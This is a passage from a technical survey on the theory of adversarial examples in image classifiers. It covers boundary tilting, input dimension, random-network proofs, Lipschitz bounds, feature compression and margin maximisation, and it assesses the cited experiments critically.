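They give an example with 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes, learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn all 5,000 pixels on the right grey to reach the boundary, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs need not have adversarial examples. This contradicts Goodfellow and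 colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause them, but is compatible with their weaker statement that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input is large enough.

Tanay and Griffin also enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, and added a little noise at both sizes. Linear SVMs had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which are root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. The change needed per pixel was almost the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

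Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got the opposite result with convolutional networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √n, and vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

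Both results can hold because a classifier can weight the pixels of an enlarged image in different ways. Suppose each pixel becomes a b × b block of copies. A classifier that divides each original weight equally among the b² copies gives the same scores as before and has the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ∞ attack needs the same ε. An ℓ2 attack has to be b times as long. For b = 200/28, multiplying Tanay and Griffin's 4.6 by b gives 33, close to the 31 they measured. If the copies instead have independent random weights, scaled to keep the typical score unchanged, the ℓ1 norm is b times as large and an ℓ∞ attack needs only ε/b. This smaller attack works by changing copies of the same pixel in opposite directions, which never happens in a real enlarged image.

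Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean, builds the first kind of reading into a network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that it shrinks the gradients at initialisation. Average pooling also made trained CIFAR-10 networks more robust than strided convolutions or max-pooling did, but by less than the theory predicted.

Robustness in linear regression also depends on how the model uses its inputs. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found that adding features can make a model more robust or more brittle. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) describes one brittle case, in which a model that fits its data with the smallest possible ℓ2 norm is attacked under an ℓ∞ constraint. The upper bound on the harm then grows with the square root of the number of features.

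### Image complexity

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that enlarging images by copying each pixel into a b × b block multiplies the limit on any classifier's ℓ2 robustness by exactly b, so the limit per pixel stays the same. Their experiments with enlarged digits fit this result. Networks trained in the ordinary way were easier to fool at larger image sizes, but after adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool them roughly doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and again at 112 × 112. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from training rather than from the number of pixels itself.

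They attribute the remaining differences between datasets to image complexity. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 inputs, close to the 3,072 of CIFAR-10 images, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

The theory behind this uses U, the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube of possible images. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to the class, the share of its images that are misclassified or lie within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label is at least

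1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form of the bound, correcting an error in the original statement. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and ε = 1 covers more than 99% of images. At 224 × 224 pixels, that is less than one brightness step per pixel. Simple images such as digits are concentrated in a small part of the cube, which makes U large and the bound weak.

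Real photographs are also crowded. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged a dataset with altered copies of its images, then estimated each class's volume by fitting a box around its images. For 96 × 96 pictures of vegetable seeds, their average estimate implies a U of at least e^80,000. The bound is then uninformative until ε reaches about 160, nearly the diagonal of the cube, which is 166. So complexity may well explain why CIFAR-10 is harder than digits, but this theorem doesn't establish that for natural images, and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

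The same researchers ran the broadest test of image size so far. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks on three tasks: naming seeds, naming foods, and identifying which AI system had generated a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for generated pictures.

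If margins stayed the same, the √n rule would predict a factor of (400/64)² ≈ 39. Among networks without defences, the factors on those two tasks ranged from 6.5 to 132, so vulnerability rose as the rule predicts, but not by the predicted amount. One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, so the number of inputs to the network can't explain why its vulnerability also rose. Larger versions of real images also contain finer detail, which a classifier may learn to depend on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

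### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes is tilted and passes close to the data. Suppose one input, x₁, is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while a second, x₂, varies by only about 0.001 around zero. The score x₁ separates the classes, with a boundary at distance 1 from a typical point. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives nearly the same values on the data and the same labels, but its boundary is only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 away. An attacker can cross this boundary by mostly changing x₂, which hardly varies in the data.

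This tilt increases the length of w from 1 to about 10 without increasing the margin, so it would show up as excessive gain. The underlying problem is still the direction of w, because the classifier gives a large weight to an input that is unrelated to the class. Dividing the whole score by ten would bring the gain back to about 1 without moving the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle between w and the line joining the average images of the two classes. They show that if the data follow a Gaussian distribution and one direction has a millionth of the variance of another, tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, so test accuracy would barely change. If the high-variance direction is the line between the class averages, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to each average.

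Enlarging the images creates many directions of this kind, because the copies of a pixel are always equal. When a linear model is trained by gradient descent, every update to w is a combination of training images, so any initial weight along such a direction stays there unless a penalty removes it. This is one way to connect the growth with √n to boundary tilting.

Overfitting can also tilt a boundary. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise. The boundary of an SVM that tolerated some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees, while that of an SVM that had to fit every training image tilted by 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled the second SVM. On images of 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. As the penalty weakened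 further, the weights shifted towards directions in which the data vary little.

The penalty helped only when applied to raw pixels. After preprocessing rescaled all directions to equal variance, an SVM with a test error of 1.5% changed its labels under perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸. Random noise could then fool it too, which is unusual for image networks.

The step from these linear models to deep networks is a hypothesis. Tanay and Griffin base it on how the perturbations look. Those for GoogLeNet look like fine noise, as do those for an overfitted SVM, whereas those for a well-regularised digit classifier resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Tanay, in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, repeats that high dimension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and calls adversarial examples a symptom of overfitting.

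*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. In its experiments, attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images closer to the natural ones, as the conjecture predicts.

Overfitting explains transfer less well, because networks that overfit different training images should tilt in different directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made this argument against earlier explanations. Tilt could still explain transfer if networks share a bias towards particular low-variance directions, but then overfitting would not be the cause. There is also evidence that tilt is not the only mechanism. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites work by Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples that stay within the set of natural-looking images and so do not depend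 on directions in which the data do not extend.

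## Proofs for networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weight matrices contain random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but mathematicians know the spectra of random matrices almost exactly, so they can prove how the network responds to small perturbations. Nobody can yet do this for a large trained network. Most of the theorems concern a network with a single output f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. An adversarial example is then an input close to x at which f has the opposite sign.

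### The spectrum of a product of Gaussian matrices

Take a d × d matrix W whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For any vector v chosen independently of W, each entry of Wv has variance ‖v‖²/d, so Wv is about as long as v. The most W can stretch any vector is a factor of about 2. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) quotes a standard result for n × m matrices with such entries and n ≤ m. All singular values lie between (√m − √n)/√d − t and (√m + √n)/√d + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−dt²/2). For a square matrix with d = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the top singular value is below 2.1 with probability at least 98.6%.

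For a product of ten independent matrices of this kind, the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the true top singular value is about 5.3. The first matrix doubles the length of the vector it stretches most, but the result points in a direction unrelated to the second matrix. The other nine matrices each leave its length roughly unchanged, so the total gain is about 2. Some other vectors are stretched moderately by all ten matrices and reach a higher gain, up to about 5.3.

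The value 5.3 comes from a short calculation. For a product of L matrices, let M(z) be the average of s²/(z − s²) over all singular values s, where z is larger than every s². In the limit of large d, M satisfies

z M = (1 + M)^(L+1).

Hence z = (1 + M)^(L+1)/M, which is smallest at M = 1/L. No positive M solves the equation for a smaller z, so this minimum marks the largest squared singular value:

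s_max² = (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

*Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026) works through the case of two matrices, where s_max² is 27/4, and states the general formula. The full distribution of the squared singular values is the Fuss–Catalan law, and Penson and Życzkowski (2011) derived an explicit density for it in *Product of Ginibre matrices*. Their matrices have complex entries, but *Composition of quantum operations and products of random matrices* (2011) notes that the same law describes products of real ones. Because the law describes the bulk of the spectrum, a few singular values could still lie above its upper edge. *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values* (2014) addresses this for complex matrices by proving that the singular values near the upper edge behave like those of a single Gaussian matrix.

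| Matrices multiplied | Product bound | Top singular value | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11.7 | 1 |

For large L the squared top singular value is close to eL, where e ≈ 2.718, so the top singular value grows like √L. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) give the same formula in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, a study of how the spectrum affects training speed. They write at one point that the top singular value itself grows linearly with depth, but in the formula only its square does.

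They also treat ReLU networks, where each layer switches off about half of its units, so the weights need variance 2/d to keep the typical gain at 1. The squared top singular value of the Jacobian is then about 2eL. For ten layers, the top singular value is about 7.4, while the product bound is (2√2)¹⁰ = 32,768.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Suppose x has length √d, so that its entries have a typical size of 1. A network with one hidden layer of k units computes

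f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x),

where ψ is the activation function, each aₗ is randomly +1 or −1, and each wₗ is a Gaussian vector of length about 1. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that a step of roughly length 1 along the gradient changes the sign of f. Their argument has three parts.

First, the typical size of the output f(x) does not grow with k. Each wₗ·x typically has magnitude around 1, so a sum of k such terms with random signs grows like √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels this growth. For ReLU units, the typical size of f(x) is √½ ≈ 0.71.

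Second, the gradient is not small. It equals (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ′(wₗ·x) wₗ, a scaled sum of k random vectors of length about 1, so the same cancellation applies. About half of the ReLU units are on, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.

Third, the gradient barely changes over the distance needed. If ψ is smooth, the matrix of second derivatives of f has a spectral norm of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so moving x by a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the number of units that switch on or off. The chance that a given unit switches is at most R√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d. For a 224 × 224 colour image and R = 1, this bound is about 1.3%.

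*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) combines three bounds. Suppose |f(x)| is at most a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. Along a step of length 2a/C in the direction that reduces |f| fastest at x, the slope stays at or above 2C/3. The output therefore changes by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so it crosses zero.

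For the ReLU network, the distance to the sign change is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ under the linear approximation. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, which has a median of 0.67. A 224 × 224 colour image scaled to length √d has length 388, so the median perturbation is about 0.17% of the image's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated 0.2% for GoogLeNet. The close match is probably a coincidence, since GoogLeNet is trained and chooses among 1,000 classes, but the random model produces perturbations on the right scale.

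Daniely and Mehalel point out that, for a random w, any attack that changes the sign of the linear function w·x almost always needs a perturbation of length at least on the order of ‖x‖/√d.

Bubeck and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each, for many values of d and k. In networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the output's sign in every case when the input dimension and the number of hidden units were both above about 50. The necessary step size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as the networks grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but had to be larger for every attack to succeed.

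The ReLU version of the model also has universal perturbations, each of which works for most inputs. A ReLU can be written as max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, and the linear term t/2 contributes the same gradient, a multiple of Σ aₗwₗ, at every input. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step in this direction would also suffice for their proof.

### From narrowing layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham proved the first ℓ2 theorem of this type, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Earlier work by Shamir and colleagues showed that changing a few entries of the input is enough to create an adversarial example, but those entries might need to move far outside their normal range.

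Narrowing layers hardly amplify their inputs. If a layer has 100 times as many inputs as outputs, its singular values all lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. When hidden units switch off, the corresponding columns drop out of the next layer's matrix. Daniely and Schacham proved that as long as a fixed share of the columns remains, the smallest singular value stays above some positive constant c. The gradient of a network with t layers is a product of such reduced matrices, so its length is at least cᵗ everywhere near x. Since |f(x)| is at most about √(ln d), following the gradient for a distance of order √(ln d) changes the sign of f. The proof relies mainly on the smallest singular values, which keep the perturbation's effect from vanishing as it passes through the network. It uses the largest ones only to show that few units switch off.

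Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, applies to every classifier but depends on how the data are distributed.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) removed the narrowing condition. To compare the gradients at x and at a nearby y, they replace the on-off pattern of x with that of y one layer at a time and bound the effect of each replacement. The hardest part is bounding these effects for all y in a ball at once. The narrowest layer so far, which they call a bottleneck, limits how many independent directions the ball's image can still extend in, so they restart the argument at each bottleneck. The constant in their perturbation size grows exponentially with depth.

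These theorems still excluded extremely wide layers, which left open whether a wide enough network might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that extreme width does not make these networks robust. The hidden units of the first layer depend on W only through the vector Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Wx, so the proof can treat it as freshly drawn. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is therefore a small multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x. Montanari and Wu then show that f is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs needed f to be nearly linear in every direction around x.

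| Theorem | Depth | Widths | Activation | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; ReLU layers must also be somewhat wider than d | Smooth or ReLU | A constant times ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | A constant times ‖x‖/√d |
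| Montanari and Wu | Fixed | All grow with d, at any rate | Almost any continuous function | Slightly more than ‖x‖/√d |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, so it contains far less randomness than a fully connected layer of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) handles this with a geometric argument. The input x has n positions with d channels each. Applying one rotation to the channels at every position turns x into another input, and on average over the random weights, the network behaves the same way on all these rotated inputs. If the network's output f is positive on a sizeable fraction of them and negative on another, then most of them lie close to a point where f changes sign. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, by which most points in a high-dimensional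 space lie close to any given large set.

For activations with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), such as tanh, the two shares are exactly equal, and the theorem holds at any depth and width provided the first layer is a random convolution. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires a fixed depth. The proof gives no method for finding the perturbation. The perturbation's guaranteed length is about ‖x‖/√d in the worst case, where d counts only the channels. A colour photograph has three channels, so the theorem guarantees little for a network that takes photographs directly as input.

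Daniely and Mehalel improved the distance to about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of entries, and proved that one gradient step reaches it with probability at least 95%. They used the same kind of Fourier decomposition that Szegedy and colleagues applied to AlexNet to show that, with probability at least 99%, all of a random convolution's singular values lie between two positive constants. Their theorem requires a fixed depth, smooth activations, and channel counts that do not grow too quickly from layer to layer. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

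### The steepest point of a random network

The existence theorems describe the gradient at one fixed input, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point anywhere. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the steepest point is not much steeper than a fixed input. With their weight scaling, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d, where d is the number of inputs. With the usual initialisation, its order doesn't depend on d or the width. For deeper networks, their upper bound exceeded their lower bound by a factor that grew exponentially with depth.

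Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) closed most of this gap in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For wide networks with L hidden layers and no biases, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant on the usual scale is of order √(1 + ln L). Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by about 2.4. When perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the constant is √d times larger, matching the growth Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for gradients at initialisation. With biases, the upper bound on the ℓ2 constant rises to about √L plus the square root of the logarithm of the width, and Dirksen and colleagues do not know whether this bound is exact.

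The sharp result needs a width of at least order d L⁶ ln(eL). For a 224 × 224 colour image and ten hidden layers, that could mean hundreds of billions of units per layer. This width condition also explains why the growth is slower than the √L in Pennington and colleagues' formula. Their formula describes networks with as many inputs as hidden units and measures the changes in all the outputs together. When the hidden layers are much wider than the input, even the Lipschitz constant of all the hidden layers together stays below a fixed number.

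Making a random network very deep can remove its adversarial examples. Two inputs at an angle θ leave a wide random ReLU layer at an angle whose cosine is (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ, so perpendicular inputs come out about 71 degrees apart. Each further layer brings them closer together. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth is at least d³ and the width is in a suitable range, then with probability at least 90% the outputs for all inputs of length 1 are nearly equal and have the same sign. Montanari and Wu object that such a network is a special case, because it assigns every input to the same class. A deep random network that used both classes would have adversarial examples by the isoperimetric argument, though one gradient step might not find them.

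### Adversarial training near initialisation

Mean-field theory studies very wide random networks by treating the inputs to their hidden units as Gaussian. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) apply it to adversarial training in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*. They write a ReLU network as f(x) = J(x)x + a(x), where J(x) is the Jacobian and a(x) collects the effects of the biases. For any fixed input, they find that the entries of J(x) are independent and Gaussian with variance ω^L/d. In a plain ReLU network, ω is half the weight variance times the width, and a residual network adds 1 to that amount. A histogram of one entry of J(x) from 10,000 random ten-layer networks matched the prediction.

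From this they derive that a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the outputs by at most

ε (1 + √(K/d)) ω^(L/2).

The usual initialisation of a plain network sets ω = 1. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 input dimensions, the formula then gives a largest gain of only 1.08 at any depth. However, the derivation applies the distribution of J at one input to the maximum over all inputs, where Dirksen and colleagues found some extra growth with depth. The formula is therefore more reliable for typical inputs.

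If ω differs from 1, the gain changes exponentially with depth. With ω = 2, for example, ten layers multiply the gain by 32. But if the network has no biases, its margins grow by the same factor, so the network is no easier to fool.

Kumano and colleagues model adversarial training as adding a penalty equal to this bound. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, which pushes ω below 1 in a plain network. Signals and gradients then shrink from layer to layer, and a network that is too deep for its width stops learning. A residual network avoids this because its ω can't fall below 1. They also predict that a measure of the network's capacity falls during training by an amount proportional to L²/N, where N is the width, so wider networks should lose less capacity. The theory covers only early training, but in their experiments width also strongly affected robustness after full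 training. The penalty counts any change in the outputs, whether or not it could change the predicted label, so this analysis can't distinguish a lower gain from a larger margin.

### Angle instead of amplification

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x exactly. If θ is the angle between x and the gradient, the linear approximation therefore puts the sign change at a distance of

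|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|.

The length of the gradient cancels. In a random network the gradient points in a nearly random direction, and when the dimension d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every vector. So |cos θ| is about 1/√d, and the boundary passes close to x.

Adversarial examples in random networks don't require gains that multiply from layer to layer, or any singular value above 1. For example, a network can consist of any number of random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, followed by a random final row of length 1. Every singular value of the product is 1, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d still changes the sign of the output. This counts against the strongest form of the explanation by size.

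The theorems don't establish that particular directions explain adversarial examples in real classifiers. The sign of a random network's output has no meaning, so neither x nor the perturbed input has a correct label, and there are no right features that the network fails to use. The theorems therefore prove that the output is sensitive to small perturbations, but not that the network makes errors. They also assume that the weights are independent of x, which stops being true as soon as training begins. Training can enlarge the margins and turn the boundary towards a direction that separates the classes well, as in Tanay and Griffin's example of half-black and half-white images.

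Adversarial examples also don't transfer between random networks, because two independently drawn networks have nearly perpendicular gradients. The typical cosine between them is about 1/388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If separately trained networks share adversarial examples, training or the data must have aligned their gradients.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same proof to apply. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. Most attacks succeeded at a distance of a few units. This distance is of the order of magnitude the theorems predict, but somewhat larger than is typical in a random network. That would happen if training had increased the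 margins more than the gradients.

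## Proofs for trained networks: which input directions the classifier uses

Theorems about trained networks assume a condition that training imposes, such as a perfect fit to the training examples, because the weights can't be treated as random. They then show which input directions the network must respond to under that condition. Most of these theorems concern linear networks or ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

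### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a network responds to only a small component of the difference between two classes, so an attacker has to change only that component. It builds on *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which derived fragility from the general hypothesis that classifiers compress their inputs.

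For example, let a₁ = (10, 0) and a₂ = (3, 1), and let the data be the four points ±a₁ ± a₂, where the label is the sign in front of a₂. The positive points are (13, 1) and (−7, 1), and the negative points are (7, −1) and (−13, −1). The only linear function that outputs exactly 1 on the positive points and −1 on the negative ones is the second coordinate, so a perturbation slightly longer than 1 can change the label this classifier gives to (13, 1). But the nearest negative point, (7, −1), is about 6.3 away, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point would give (13, 1) the same label under any perturbation shorter than about 3.2. The linear classifier can't use the first coordinate, although a₂ has its largest entry there, because a₁ adds 10 or −10 to it regardless of the label.

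The theorem for binary labels extends this to d dimensions. Let A be a d × d matrix with columns a₁, …, a_d, whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. Each data point is x = Az, where every entry of z is 1 or −1, so there are 2^d points. The label is the last entry, z_d. The network is linear, with any number of layers, so its output is w·x for some vector w. Gao and colleagues assume that w·x = z_d at every data point.

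They then use the QR decomposition A = QR. The columns q₁, …, q_d of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The decomposition takes the columns of A in order and splits each into a part that the earlier columns can already produce and a perpendicular remainder. The remainder of the last column is R_dd q_d, with R_dd > 0. The proof has three steps:

1. The bottom row of R has a single nonzero entry, R_dd, so q_d·x = R_dd z_d for every data point.
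2. The vector w = q_d/R_dd therefore gives the required outputs. No other vector does, because the data points span the whole space.
3. Adding −2R_dd z_d q_d to x changes the output from z_d to −z_d. Half of this perturbation already reaches the decision boundary.

The column a_d has length about √d, spread evenly over d perpendicular directions. The other columns span all but one of these directions, so R_dd is the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian variable, whatever d is. With probability 95%, a perturbation of length 1.96 is enough to reach the boundary.

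The distance between the classes, in contrast, grows with d. Gao and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, points with different labels are at least α√d apart for some constant α > 0. If the nearest point with the other label differs from x only in z_d, it is 2‖a_d‖, or about 2√d, away. The nearest-point classifier then tolerates perturbations of up to about √d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that would be about 388, compared with less than 2 for the linear network.

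The length of x is about d, so the linear network fails at a relative perturbation of order 1/d, compared with 1/√d in the theorems for random weights. The data explain part of this difference, because even the nearest-point classifier tolerates only about 1/√d here.

### The angle between the gradient and the nearest other class

Gao and colleagues also give a general form for nonlinear networks. Let x′ be the nearest point to x that belongs to another class, and let L be the distance between them. Let g be the logit of the class of x minus the logit of the class of x′. Along the straight line from x to x′, g changes by

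∫₀ᴸ ‖∇g‖ cos θ ds,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient instead changes g by ‖∇g‖ per unit of distance. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker achieves the same change over a distance of only L|cos θ|, with cos θ averaged along the line. The network's tolerance is then about |cos θ| times that of the nearest-point classifier. In the two-input example, |cos θ| is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, which matches the ratio of 1 to 3.2.

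They contrast this with the work of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its length. But angle and length are hard to separate, because if g has to change by a fixed amount D between x and x′, the typical gradient length must be D/(L|cos θ|), so a badly aligned gradient is also a long one. The angle helps to explain why the gain is high relative to the margin. In the linear theorem, the exact fit leaves no freedom to turn the gradient towards x′.

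### Tests of the prediction

Gao and colleagues tested the linear theorem with d = 12, which gives 4,096 data points. They multiplied every column of A except the last by 5, which leaves R_dd unchanged, and trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units. Of 50 runs, 20 classified every training point correctly. Of those, they kept the 18 in which the learned direction had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted one, ignoring its sign. The measured ratio, the cosine between the learned direction and a_d, averaged 0.3645, and the predicted ratio, R_dd/‖a_d‖, averaged 0.3280. Within a run, the two differed by 0.037 on average.

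This agreement is partly due to selection. The cosine between q_d and a_d is R_dd/‖a_d‖ by definition, so keeping only learned directions near q_d makes a close match likely. The more informative result is that 18 of the 20 networks found this direction. One of the ten runs listed individually did not, and its measured ratio was 0.78, where the theorem predicted 0.07. That network still classified every point correctly, and the average data point was about ten times as far from the boundary as predicted. A network can therefore label every point correctly without producing the exact outputs of 1 and −1 that the theorem assumes.

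The predicted ratio averages about 0.24 over all random matrices of this size, so the retained runs had better-separated classes than usual. This is probably because training fails more often when the classes are less well separated. The measured and predicted averages also matched at other values of d from 7 to 17. Over that range, 1/√d falls only from 0.38 to 0.24, so the experiments provide little evidence about inputs with thousands of dimensions.

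For ReLU networks, the general form is the relevant prediction. In 50 networks with one hidden layer and d = 12, the average cosine between the gradient and the line joining two points that differ only in z_d was about 0.33, and it barely changed along the line. At d = 17, they also ran a gradient-based attack on ten points from each class:

| Class | Smallest perturbation found | Divided by ‖a_d‖ = 5.19 | Cosine |
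|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Negative | 0.76 | 0.146 | 0.150 |

This is a better test because the attack measures the perturbation independently of the cosine. But any network would pass if it were nearly linear between the two points and its boundary were near the midpoint.

In the test on handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues used five images of a 7 and erased part of the upper stroke in each until a convolutional network read the digit as a 1. They took half the distance between the original and edited images as the smallest change that should alter the label, and compared it with a fast-gradient-sign attack.

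| Image | Attack length / half-distance | Cosine at the original image | Prediction using gradient lengths too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from the integral along the line, divided by the gradient's length at the original image. It is close to the attack's result for four of the five images. The cosine alone is close only for the first image and is too small by a factor of two to three for the others. A fast-gradient-sign attack doesn't minimize the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which may explain part of the mismatch.

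The ImageNet experiment paired four photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds and used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network. The attacks were 6% to 8% as long as half the distance between the photographs, while the full integral predicted 3% to 8%. The reported cosines along the lines between the photographs never exceeded 0.02 in absolute value and were mostly below 0.01. For the integral to produce the predicted values, the gradients partway between the photographs must have been roughly ten times as long as those at the springers. That contradicts the assumption of similar gradient lengths, under which the cosine alone gives the ratio. The four attack lengths also differ by only about 1%, which suggests that they depended more on the attack's step size than on the photographs.

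The comparison with a nearest-point classifier is reasonable for the synthetic data, where that classifier is always right and its decision boundary is as far as possible from every point. It is much less suitable for photographs, because the nearest image in pixel distance often shows something else, and a good classifier need not respond to the pixel differences between two dogs in different poses and surroundings. A small cosine with that difference is therefore not evidence that the network fails to use useful information.

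Any linear function with the required outputs has the weakness described by the linear theorem, whether or not it came from training a neural network. The theorem proves that a perfect fit can force a classifier to rely on a short component of the class difference, but the tests on real images are too few and too indirect to show that this is the root cause of adversarial examples.

### Which solutions gradient training prefers

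A ReLU network can usually fit its training data in many different ways. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky in later work, proved which solutions an idealised form of training approaches. Take a network with one hidden layer, a single output N(x) and labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. Train all its weights and biases, which together form the vector θ, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic or exponential loss. If the training loss ever becomes small enough that the network classifies every example correctly, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a candidate solution of

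minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A candidate solution here satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum, but may not be the true minimum. Researchers call this tendency margin maximisation because the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 also have the largest margin for their size.

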